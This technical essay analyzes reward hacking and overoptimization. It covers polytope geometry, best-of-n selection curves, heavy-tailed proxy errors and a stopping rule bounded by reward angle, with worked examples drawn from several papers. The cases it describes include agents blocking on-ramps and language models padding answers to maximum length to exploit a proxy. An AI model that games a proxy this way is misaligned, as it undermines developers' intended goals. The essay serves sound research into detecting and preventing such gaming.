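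A bounded task may not meet the last condition. If the omitted attributes cannot fall far, the possible loss is limited, although the first theorem still applies and the robot still drives them to their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that true performance does not fall if the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. They acknowledge that this is hard to do without a list of those attributes.

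*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a related idea from economics to AI systems. An agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, but the evaluation covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the resulting work is worse than the best division of effort would produce and, under an extra symmetry assumption, that every unmeasured aspect gets too little effort. The result compares final states, so it does not imply that true performance falls during training. In the square, the final policy scores 1.0, far below the possible 2 but above the initial 0.5.

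### When a small error is enough

Even a small angle between the rewards can lead to a terrible outcome if the polytope has the wrong shape. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an environment with three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The intermediate state is valuable only because it leads to the goal, but the proxy mistakenly gives it a reward of its own.

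Suppose the reward M for reaching the goal is 200, and an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds once every hundred steps on average. An agent that always heads for the goal then gets a true reward of about 1.95 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 10 for each step in the intermediate state, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that stays there forever gets a proxy reward of 10 per step, compared with about 2 for always heading for the goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

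The agent can never spend much of its time at the goal, so the set of possible policies is nearly flat. The true reward and the line perpendicular to the set's long upper edge both point almost straight up. A slight tilt in the proxy is enough to cross that line and move the optimum to the far end of the edge. This result covers only the optimum, not the path toward it, but it shows why a small angle between the proxy and the true reward doesn't guarantee a good outcome under full optimization.

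*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a rise and fall in true performance by varying the agent's capability rather than following it through training. In the paper's model, a designer can convey only limited information about what they want, and most outcomes that a very capable agent could bring about are far worse than the status quo. Optimizing the proxy with full knowledge of the environment then ends in catastrophe, while an agent with suitably limited capability improves on the status quo. The conclusion depends on the assumption that extreme outcomes are mostly bad, which is more plausible for an agent that runs a power grid than for one that writes two-sentence summaries.

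### From small environments to neural networks

Part of the polytope account applies exactly to language models that give a single answer to each request. The average reward is still the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, whatever system produces those probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that training on human feedback is essentially a problem with one decision per episode, where occupancy measures and answer probabilities contain the same information. Using a neural network mainly changes the path training takes and where that path starts.

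Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow steepest ascent but do not prove it. Language models usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never makes them exactly zero, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes. So the path can approach a face but never reach it. Two mathematical studies, *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) and *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024), analyze an idealized algorithm called natural policy gradient. This algorithm follows a form of steepest ascent through the polytope, but with a different measure of distance. Under that measure, raising a probability from 1% to 2% is a bigger move than raising it from 50% to 51%.

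In the square, this algorithm produces a smooth curve instead of a sharp corner. True reward peaks at about 1.09, near p = 0.97 and q = 0.84, before either probability reaches its limit. It then declines toward 1.0. Both methods in the prevalence study would produce the same curve here.

For single answers, the moment of the turn also has a simple description. If the algorithm can adjust the probability of each answer y to a request x separately, then after an amount of training s the policy is

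$$\pi_s(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{s\,\hat r(x,y)}$$

where r̂ is the proxy and r* the true reward. Differentiating the average true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_s(\cdot \mid x)}(\hat r, r^*)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between proxy and true reward among the policy's current answers to the same request, averaged over requests. True performance peaks when this average changes from positive to negative. In the square, the summarizer soon includes the detail in nearly every summary of the first type, so those summaries hardly vary any more. Most of the remaining variation is in the second type, where the proxy and the true reward disagree.

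Practical training departs further from this ideal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that ordinary policy gradient can stall near a bad answer with only a middling proxy score, a corner that steepest ascent would leave immediately. A neural network also cannot adjust each answer separately, because changing its weights to improve one answer alters many others. Training can therefore change direction, and true performance can fall, while the policy is still well inside the polytope.

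The starting point may matter even more. Steepest ascent from the middle of the polytope guarantees an initial rise in true reward, but a pretrained language model starts near the boundary, because it already gives almost every possible string a probability close to zero. A better starting policy can gain less from the correct part of the proxy and still lose as much from the incorrect part. Suppose the summarizer in the square starts at (0.99, 0.5) because it has already learned to include the detail for the first type. Its true reward starts at 1.48, rises only to 1.495 at the edge and then falls to 1.0.

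The angle is also harder to interpret in a large model because it gives equal weight to every action in every state, however rarely any policy reaches that state. Two rewards can agree on everything the current policy does and still be far apart because they differ in situations it has never met. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the downturn in language models to the extremal mechanism, in which the proxy is wrong about unfamiliar outputs. This is compatible with the polytope explanation, where those errors are present from the start as wrong entries in the proxy's list of rewards and begin to matter when the policy produces the affected outputs more often. However, the angle depends on those entries, and nobody has data on them.

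Laidlaw and colleagues measure similarity differently, as the correlation between proxy and true reward on the states and actions of a base policy. They tested this with neural networks in four realistic settings. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The table shows median true reward, where higher is better. The last column shows results for training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

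| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model, human-feedback training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In every setting, optimization with a penalty improved on the base policy, and optimization without one ended far below it. This is consistent with true performance rising and then falling, although the end results alone don't show whether the unpenalized runs improved before they collapsed. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty, which a developer with only the proxy could not do.

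In the legal-question experiment in *Better Call Reward*, training drove the language model's answers to the maximum permitted length. Policies that give only maximum-length answers form a face of the polytope, so this run reached an easily identified boundary. The smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the reward for correct answers on the training questions stayed near zero. Because true performance barely improved before the policy reached the boundary, reaching it cannot explain why true performance stopped improving.

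## Why does it turn down when the best of many candidates is chosen?

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so there is no path that could run into a boundary. The number of candidates only determines how high the chosen answer tends to be in the proxy's ranking. True performance can therefore fall only if answers near the top of that ranking are worse on average than answers somewhat below them, which depends on the proxy's errors.

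### Normally distributed error

In the simplest model, the proxy score X̂ is the true reward X plus an independent error Z. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score x̂ has an expected true reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)$$

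The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. If X and Z both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half, so an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an average true reward of 1.5.

| Candidates | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average proxy score | 2.18 | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| Winner's average true reward | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |

With more candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true reward by a wider margin, much as the highest bid in an auction tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. But the winner's expected true reward never falls. The same is true of any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a uniform or exponential one, because a higher score then never makes a lower true reward more likely.

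Gao and colleagues use this model to interpret their fitted curves. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to the distance d, so they attribute the difference between that slope and α to ordinary noise.

### An error confined to the top

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the proxy score can be replaced by a percentile u, the answer's rank among everything the starting policy might write for the same request. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. If g(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u, the winner's expected true reward is

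$$f(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

With normal errors, g rises all the way to the top. Now take g(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Up to about the 90th percentile, the second term is negligible and true reward simply equals the percentile. It peaks at 0.945 near the 95th percentile, then drops to 0.62 at the 99th, 0.09 at the 99.9th and zero at the very top. The integral gives

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100} = \frac{99n}{(n+1)(n+100)}$$

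| Candidates | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average percentile | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Chance that the winner is past the peak of g | 5% | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Winner's average true reward | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

True reward is highest at 10 candidates. By then, more than a third of the winners come from the region where higher scores mean worse answers, but improvements elsewhere still make up for the losses there. With 100 candidates, the whole gain is gone.

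The peak comes later when overrated answers are rarer. If the exponent is k instead of 100, true reward peaks at √k candidates. With k = 10,000, the bad region is about a hundred times narrower, and true reward peaks at 0.98 with 100 candidates.

A test on ordinary answers would barely reveal this flaw. If every answer has the average true reward for its percentile, the correlation between percentile and true reward is 0.97. Yet choosing the top-ranked of 1,000 answers gives far worse results than taking the first answer generated.

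### The single-peak theorem

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a similar example in which the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and its expected value peaks at 12 or 13 candidates. They also state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, f either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

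The theorem covers any method with a setting that shifts probability steadily toward higher-scoring answers as it is raised. More precisely, the ratio of the new density to the old one must increase with u, and so must the rate at which the log density changes with the setting. Best-of-n meets both conditions, as do policies that weight answers exponentially by proxy score, like the idealized training in the previous section.

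Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by the slope of true reward at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

| Regime | Slope at the bottom | Slope at the top | True reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive | rises |
| Reward hacking | positive | negative | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | negative | positive | falls, then rises |
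| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative | falls |

Setting the derivative of f to zero gives the condition for the peak:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. With 10 candidates, this threshold is at about the 90th percentile, and adding one more candidate moves probability from below it to above it. At the peak, the true reward gained above the threshold equals the true reward lost below it. Equivalently, the covariance between true reward and ln u among the winners is zero, much like the covariance condition for training. When the true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰, this condition becomes 1/(n + 1)² = 100/(n + 100)², which gives n = 10.

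### The missing assumption

The proof in the appendix has a gap. For a given n, Khalaf and colleagues consider the function g(u)(1/n + ln u), which changes sign at most once as u increases. They then apply a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which implies that when a fixed function is averaged against densities of this kind, the average changes sign no more often than the function does. But their function changes with n, so the theorem doesn't apply, and a simple example shows that the conclusion can be false.

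Let the true reward be 1 for answers between the 80th and 90th percentiles, 1 for the top 0.001%, and 0 for everything else. Then

$$f(n) = 0.9^n - 0.8^n + 1 - 0.99999^n$$

| Candidates | 1 | 6 | 88 | 10,000 | 31,400 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average true reward | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

True reward peaks at 6 candidates, falls almost to zero at 88 and then rises toward 1. This true reward is bounded and non-negative, as the theorem requires. The jumps in it don't cause this pattern, since smoothing them slightly would barely change the numbers. Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim of "at most one extremum" in their NeurIPS slides, again without any condition on the true reward.

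A condition on the shape of g repairs the result. Integrating by parts turns the derivative of f into

$$f'(n) = \int_0^1 g'(u)\,\ln(1/u)\;u^n\,du$$

Here the function g′(u) ln(1/u) does not depend on n, so Karlin's theorem applies. Because ln(1/u) is positive, the function changes sign only where g′ does. The best-of-n curve therefore has no more turns than the plot of true reward against proxy percentile. If true reward rises up to some percentile and falls after it, the best-of-n curve has at most one peak.

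We can see why without Karlin's theorem. Each additional candidate shifts weight toward higher percentiles. If everything harmful lies above everything helpful, then once the harm outweighs the help, adding candidates can only increase the harm relative to the help. This argument doesn't apply to the example with two bands, because something helpful lies above the harm there.

The table of regimes needs a correction too. The slope at the very bottom of the ranking describes answers that best-of-n rarely picks, so it is a poor guide to whether a second candidate helps. For example, a true reward of 2u − 3u² + u³ rises from the bottom, peaks at the 42nd percentile and falls from there to the top. The table classifies this as reward hacking, where average true reward rises and then falls as n grows. But the average drops from 0.25 with one candidate to 0.23 with two and 0.20 with three, because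 the better of two candidates is usually already past the peak. The slope at the top is more informative because its sign, when it isn't zero, gives the direction in which true reward moves once n is large enough.

### Stopping at the first decline

If g has a single peak, someone who can measure true reward accurately and increases n step by step can stop at the first decline, because no larger n would do better. HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, also relies on there being only one peak when it solves the condition for the peak. In the example with two bands, that condition holds at about 6 candidates and again at about 88, where true reward is at its lowest.

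A single peak is plausible when the proxy has one main flaw that affects only the highest scores. It is less plausible for a mixture of requests, because the condition applies to g averaged over all of them. Suppose true reward is u − u⁹ for half of the requests and u¹⁰⁰⁰ − u⁹⁰⁰⁰ for the other half. Each kind has one peak, at 3 candidates for the first and 3,000 for the second. The average over both kinds is 0.25 at 3 candidates, falls to 0.08 at 95 and rises back to 0.25 at 3,000. Choosing n separately for each kind would give an average of 0.5.

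The evidence from real reward models is limited. A formula with a single peak fit Gao and colleagues' average curves up to 60,000 candidates. Individual requests can be less orderly. On their riddle about holes and water, the chosen answer's gold score fell and then recovered. These scores come from single draws rather than averages, so they don't establish a second peak, but they don't suggest a smooth hump either.

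For a second rise to matter, the developer must also be able to sample enough candidates to benefit from it. In the example with two bands, true reward regains its earlier peak only at about 31,400 candidates, so a developer who can sample at most 1,000 loses nothing by stopping at 6. Ruling out a late rise takes a lot of sampling, because only one answer in 100,000 comes from the top 0.001%, and someone would have to judge the true quality of several of them. The proxy's ranking can't replace that judgment, since the ranking is the same whatever the shape of g.

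### Heavy-tailed error

An independent error can also cause a downturn if extreme values are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high proxy score most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer.

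Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. Suppose also that the error exceeds z with probability 1/z² for any z above 1. The table shows what happens when we keep only answers above a given proxy score.

| Keep answers scoring above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers kept | 100% | 62.5% | 18% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
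| Share of those that are good | 50% | 80% | 69% | 55% | 50.5% |

Mild selection removes bad answers, but harsh selection removes good and bad answers almost equally, because an answer that scores above 101 needs an error of at least 100 whether it is good or bad. If the error were instead normal with standard deviation 1, 76% of answers scoring above 1 would be good, as would 94% of those scoring above 3, and the share would approach 100% as the threshold rose further. An exponential error with mean 1 is the borderline case, where the share of good answers is 73% at every threshold from 1 up.

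Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes for independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true reward has a sufficiently thinner tail, raising the threshold eventually brings expected true reward back to its pre-selection average. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and true reward has no upper limit, expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. These results carry over roughly to best-of-n, whose winner usually comes from about the top 1/n of answers.

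How the tail of the true reward compares with the tail of the error matters as much as how heavy either one is. If true reward had the same heavy tail as the error, about half of the extreme scores would come from extremely good answers, and harsh selection would increase true reward. The strong form of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* depends on the same comparison.

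If the error is independent of true reward, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to beat the other candidates, whatever they score. Independent error, even when heavy-tailed, can therefore eliminate the gain from best-of-n but cannot push true reward below its starting value, which is that of a random choice. The curve for u − u¹⁰⁰ ends far below its starting value, so the errors behind it must depend on the quality of the answer.

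Kwa and colleagues suggest that a bounded or light-tailed reward can prevent the problem. In best-of-n, compressing the proxy's scale has no effect because the ranking stays the same, but clipping helps because it creates ties. If the program treats all scores above 2 as equal and picks among them at random, the share of good answers in the example approaches 80% as n grows and stays there, although choosing where to clip is the same problem as choosing where to stop.

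### Heavy tails and KL divergence

Heavy tails also undermine limits on KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose that scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Answers that score above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ draws. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 draws raises the average score by about 15 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Its other answers are almost unchanged, so true performance need not improve.

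Best-of-n would need around 10¹⁸ candidates to find such an answer. Reinforcement learning might reach one in small steps, but the theorem only shows that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think the divergence is more likely to grow than to vanish.

With a light-tailed independent error, the idealized training from the previous section has no such problem. After an amount of training s, the weight it gives each answer splits into one factor for the true reward, e^(sX), and another for the error, e^(sZ). Because the two are independent, the error's factor cancels when true reward is averaged:

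$$\mathbb{E}_s[X] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X e^{s(X+Z)}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s(X+Z)}]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X e^{sX}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]}$$

True performance then rises exactly as it would with a perfect proxy. The cancellation requires the average of e^(sZ) to be finite, but it is always infinite for a heavy-tailed error with large positive values.

### What real reward models suggest

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on the chat texts. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

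Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million candidates has the same divergence and would raise the average score far more.

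These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but only for two fairly old reward models and one search method. If the errors were also independent of true reward, there should be no overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on true reward, so optimizing a policy toward high errors may also bring out features that make answers worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might instead have heavier tails than open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

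In one of their examples, a slight dependence between the proxy's error and true reward is enough to cause the downturn. True reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals true reward for every answer more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers can be overrated.

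| Keep answers scoring above | 1 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers kept | 37% | 1.8% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Their average true reward | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Mild selection works well because truly good answers pass the threshold. At a threshold of 4 almost none of them do, so nearly all the answers that pass are mediocre ones with a large error. As the threshold rises, average true reward tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better mediocre answers need a smaller error to pass. Their point still holds because true reward stays bounded. The example also has a second rise, this time with normal errors, although reaching it takes far harsher selection than anyone is likely to use.

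Nobody could have detected this flaw from the distribution of proxy scores, because it shows how often extreme scores occur but not whether good or mediocre answers receive them.

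## Can a stopping rule guarantee that true performance never falls?

A stopping rule can guarantee that true performance never falls if the developer knows a limit on how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski and colleagues express this limit as θ, an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Their rule stops training before any true reward within that bound could fall. In their tests it prevented every fall, but it often gave up a large share of the reward. For language models, nobody has a bound that is both reliable and small enough to be useful.

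### The rule

The rule compares each policy with the next one in training. It divides the gain in proxy return by the distance between the two occupancy measures, and training stops when the result falls below a threshold:

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert$$

Here R₁ is the proxy, and MR₁ is what remains of it after removing the parts that cannot affect how policies rank. The length of MR₁ is the fastest possible rate of proxy gain per unit of distance. The developer keeps πᵢ, the last policy before the step that failed the test. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed and would stop before the first step, where the rate is highest. The formula above follows the paper's formal statement of the rule.)

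In the summarizer example, where the possible policies form a square, the proxy 2p + q lies 53.13 degrees from the true reward 2p − q. The sine of that angle is 0.8 and the proxy vector has length 2.24, so the threshold is their product, 1.79. On the first stretch, from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.75), the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance. Along the edge it gains only 1, so the rule stops at (1, 0.75), where true reward peaks.

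The table shows what happens with other bounds and other true rewards.

| True reward | Actual angle | Bound used | Threshold | Rule stops at | True reward there | True reward at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p − q | 53.13° | 53.13° | 1.79 | (1, 0.75) | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2p − q | 53.13° | 20° | 0.76 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2p + 0.5q | 12.5° | 53.13° | 1.79 | (1, 0.75) | 2.38 | 2.50 |
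| 0.4p + 2.2q | 53.13° | 53.13° | 1.79 | (1, 0.75) | 2.05 | 2.60 |

With a false bound of 20 degrees, training continues to the corner and true reward falls. With a true but loose bound, training stops too soon, although any bound between 12.5 and 26.5 degrees would have let it finish. In the last row, the bound is exactly right, but the rule still stops training too soon because it has to allow for 2p − q, which satisfies the same bound.

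### Why the guarantee holds

Let α again be the angle between a training step and the proxy. The proxy gain per unit of distance is cos α times the length of MR₁, so the test is whether cos α is less than sin θ. For θ up to 90 degrees, this is equivalent to whether α + θ exceeds 90 degrees.

The true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, and the step is at an angle α to the proxy, so the angle between the true reward and the step is at most α + θ. If that sum is 90 degrees or less, the step cannot lower the true reward. If the sum is greater, we can tilt the proxy vector away from the step by θ to get a reward that satisfies the bound but falls during the step. Someone who knows only the proxy and θ therefore cannot guarantee that such a step won't lower true performance.

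The argument works for any two policies, whatever algorithm produced them, but it doesn't cover what happens between them. Steepest ascent matters only for the timing of the stop. α never shrinks along its path, so every step after the first failure would fail too. With another algorithm, some later steps might pass, so the rule could stop earlier than necessary, but the guarantee would still hold.

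Karwowski and colleagues also claim that the rule is worst-case optimal, meaning that it picks the policy on the path with the highest guaranteed return. A policy's guaranteed return is the lowest return it gets under any of the true rewards that satisfy the bound and have the same length. The chosen policy's guaranteed return is at least as high as that of every earlier policy, since no step up to that point could have lowered the return under any of these rewards.

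However, stopping by this rule doesn't always guarantee a larger gain than training for longer. In the three-request example from the discussion of boundaries, the proxy is 3p + 2q + r and the bound is 16 degrees. The threshold is 1.03 and the proxy gains only 1 per unit of distance on the last stretch, so the rule stops at (1, 1, 0.75). The guaranteed gain since the start of training is 2.49 there, but it would be 2.55 at the corner (1, 1, 1). The last stretch lowers some of the possible true rewards, but those had already gained more than the minimum. The rule is the right choice for someone who must rule out any fall, but not always for someone who wants the largest guaranteed gain.

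### Optimizing the worst case directly

A second method in the paper aims at the best guaranteed result and searches all policies instead of following one path. It splits each occupancy measure into a part along the proxy's direction and a part η⊥ perpendicular to it, then maximizes

$$J_{R_1}(\pi) - \tan(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert\,\lVert \eta_\perp\rVert$$

Perpendicular movement adds no proxy reward but could lower the true reward, so the method penalizes it. The penalty factor tan θ is 0.29 at 16 degrees and 1.33 at 53 degrees, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90. Karwowski and colleagues prove that every local maximum is a global maximum, so an optimizer cannot get stuck at a worse one.

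In the three-request example, this method picks the corner that the stopping rule misses. In the square with θ = 53.13 degrees, it picks the same point as the rule. Neither method finds the square's best policy, (1, 0), because the proxy gives no reason to lower q. The paper's experiments test only the stopping rule.

### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the simulated environments of their prevalence study, where they had generated both rewards and so knew the angle between them. True performance never fell before the rule stopped training, though numerical instability left 320 of the 30,400 data points without a result. The table shows the percentage of true reward lost by stopping early under the training method that gradually withdraws a bonus for randomness. The other training method gave similar figures.

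| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44 | 44 | 72 |
| Grid with one penalty-free path | 41 | 36 | 70 |
| Plain grid | 29 | 21 | 46 |
| Branching tree | 20 | 10 | 36 |
| Random transitions | 10 | 0.1 | 15 |

Losses were smaller when the angle was small. Some losses were negative, down to −62%, meaning that stopping early gave better results than full optimization. But true performance fell in only about a fifth of the original runs, and in the rest, stopping early could only lower the true reward or leave it unchanged.

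Even in runs where true performance fell, stopping often lost more performance than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs. It implies that, on average, stopping prevented as much loss as it caused when the fall was about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies, and caused more than it prevented when the fall was smaller. The line explained only 23% of the variation among runs.

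In the square, only a quarter of the directions within 53.13 degrees of the proxy correspond to true rewards that fall along the edge. The losses come from the other three quarters, where the true reward would rise but the rule stops anyway because it might fall.

The paper also bounds how far the chosen policy πₙ can fall short of the best policy π⋆ for the true reward R₀. With both rewards scaled to length 1 and θ as the actual angle between them, the bound is

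$$J_{R_0}(\pi_\star) - J_{R_0}(\pi_n) \le \operatorname{diameter}(\Omega) - \lVert \eta^{\pi_n} - \eta^{\pi_0}\rVert \cos\theta$$

The diameter of the polytope Ω is the most that any reward of length 1 can vary between two policies. The second term is the gain since the start. In the square, the bound is 1.08, or 2.41 in the units of the example. The actual shortfall is 0.75 and the true reward has a range of 3, so the bound is not very informative.

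The proof also treats all the distance from the start as movement in the proxy's direction, which is correct only until the path first turns. If the rule allows training to continue past that turn, a safe bound can count only the distance covered before it and is therefore even looser.

### Does the rule stop too early to be useful?

When Karwowski and colleagues posted about the paper on a forum in October 2023, one commenter predicted that the rule would stop too early to be useful. The commenter imagined an agent playing a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right. At first, moving right would make Mario fall into pits more often than pressing buttons at random. If the true reward were for falling into pits, it would therefore rise at first and then drop once the agent learned to jump. To rule out any such drop in true reward, the agent would have to stop before clearing the first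 obstacle.

Another commenter replied that a bound on the angle can rule out a reward that is this strongly opposed to the proxy. They added that the rule tracks changes in occupancy measures, while the objection seemed to concern changes in the policy. But they called obtaining a bound "a pretty big question" and did not evaluate any of the existing ideas for doing so.

The reply is correct, but it makes the result depend on the size of θ. Suppose a task consists of many independent yes-or-no choices that come up equally often, as in the square. Each choice contributes its squared weight to the squared length of the proxy vector. Under steepest ascent, the rule stops when the choices that can still change contribute less than sin²θ of the total. This threshold is 64% for a bound of 53 degrees, 25% for 30 degrees and 3% for 10 degrees. If all the choices have equal weight, the rule with a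 bound of 53 degrees stops training when just over a third of them have reached their limits.

The gain in true reward also depends on the starting policy. For the summarizer that starts at (0.99, 0.5), the correct bound allows training only as far as the edge, which raises true reward by 0.015. The rule prevents the later fall, but the developer could have avoided it by not training at all.

### Estimating the angle

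Karwowski and colleagues suggest obtaining θ either from knowledge of how the proxy was learned, including the algorithm and the amount of data, or from direct but expensive measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgments. For the second approach, they refer to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which defines a family of distances between reward functions that includes a version of this angle.

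Like the angle, these distances ignore parts of a reward that cannot affect rankings. For example, a reward function can add a bonus when an agent enters a state and subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. Over a whole episode these terms cancel, except for an amount that depends only on the starting state. Skalse and colleagues show how to remove such terms using the expected future reward from each state.

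If a model gives one answer to each request, this amounts to subtracting each request's average score. The cosine of the angle is then the ordinary correlation between what remains of the proxy reward and what remains of the true reward, with every possible answer to every request weighted equally.

Estimating a correlation doesn't take many labels. If 100 randomly chosen answers with expert ratings show a correlation of 0.6, the best estimate of the angle is 53 degrees, and the 95% upper limit is about 61 degrees by a standard calculation. With 1,000 answers, the limit would be about 56 degrees.

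It is hard to choose which answers to rate. Nearly all possible summaries are gibberish, and rating gibberish gives little information about the summaries that a model writes. Rating ordinary summaries instead measures a different correlation. Skalse and colleagues also warn that a learned reward may be accurate on a test set but not stay accurate under optimization.

John Wentworth raised a related objection in a comment on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post. He argued that optimizing a proxy gives nearly the best result if the proxy is close to the true objective everywhere, but that in the classic failures the proxy breaks down completely in some circumstances. For example, when Soviet factories were rewarded for the number of nails they produced, they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

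Oliver Hayman, one of the paper's authors, replied that the angle covers such cases because it weights all states and actions equally, including those that ordinary behavior rarely reaches. He concluded that the results are mainly useful for training methods that can approximate the distance between rewards, and acknowledged that many of the numbers involved are "quite hard to approximate". His reply defends the theorem, but it also means a developer can't estimate θ from ordinary behavior alone.

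### Why equal weights fail for language models

Equal weighting makes the rule unusable for whole answers from a language model, even if someone could estimate the angle. The proxy vector has an entry for each of the roughly 10²³⁵ possible fifty-token summaries, so its length is the standard deviation of the scores times the square root of that number, or roughly 10¹¹⁷ standard deviations.

Suppose a training step moves a tenth of the probability from one summary to another that scores four standard deviations higher. The proxy score then rises by about 2.8 standard deviations per unit of distance. The step passes the test only if sin θ is below about 10⁻¹¹⁷, and no amount of labeling could establish that.

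The proof also works if answers are weighted by how often the starting policy gives them rather than equally, because it requires only a consistent way to measure lengths and angles. The cosine of the angle then equals the correlation between proxy and true reward among the starting policy's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues also use this correlation to measure similarity. The distance between policies must change too, so that a shift toward answers the starting policy rarely gives counts as a larger move.

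We can apply this version of the rule to best-of-n in the earlier example, where an answer at percentile u of the proxy's ranking has a true reward of u − u¹⁰⁰. If the percentile is the proxy score, its correlation with the true reward is 0.97, which gives an angle of 14 degrees. The rule then stops at 8 candidates, where the average true reward is 0.815. The peak is 0.818, at 10 candidates.

Two changes to the example spoil this result. First, suppose answers at the same percentile vary in quality, which lowers the correlation to 0.6 but leaves the average at each percentile unchanged. The best-of-n curve stays the same, but the rule now stops at 2 candidates, where average true reward is 0.65, because it cannot distinguish harmless variation from a flaw that optimization will exploit.

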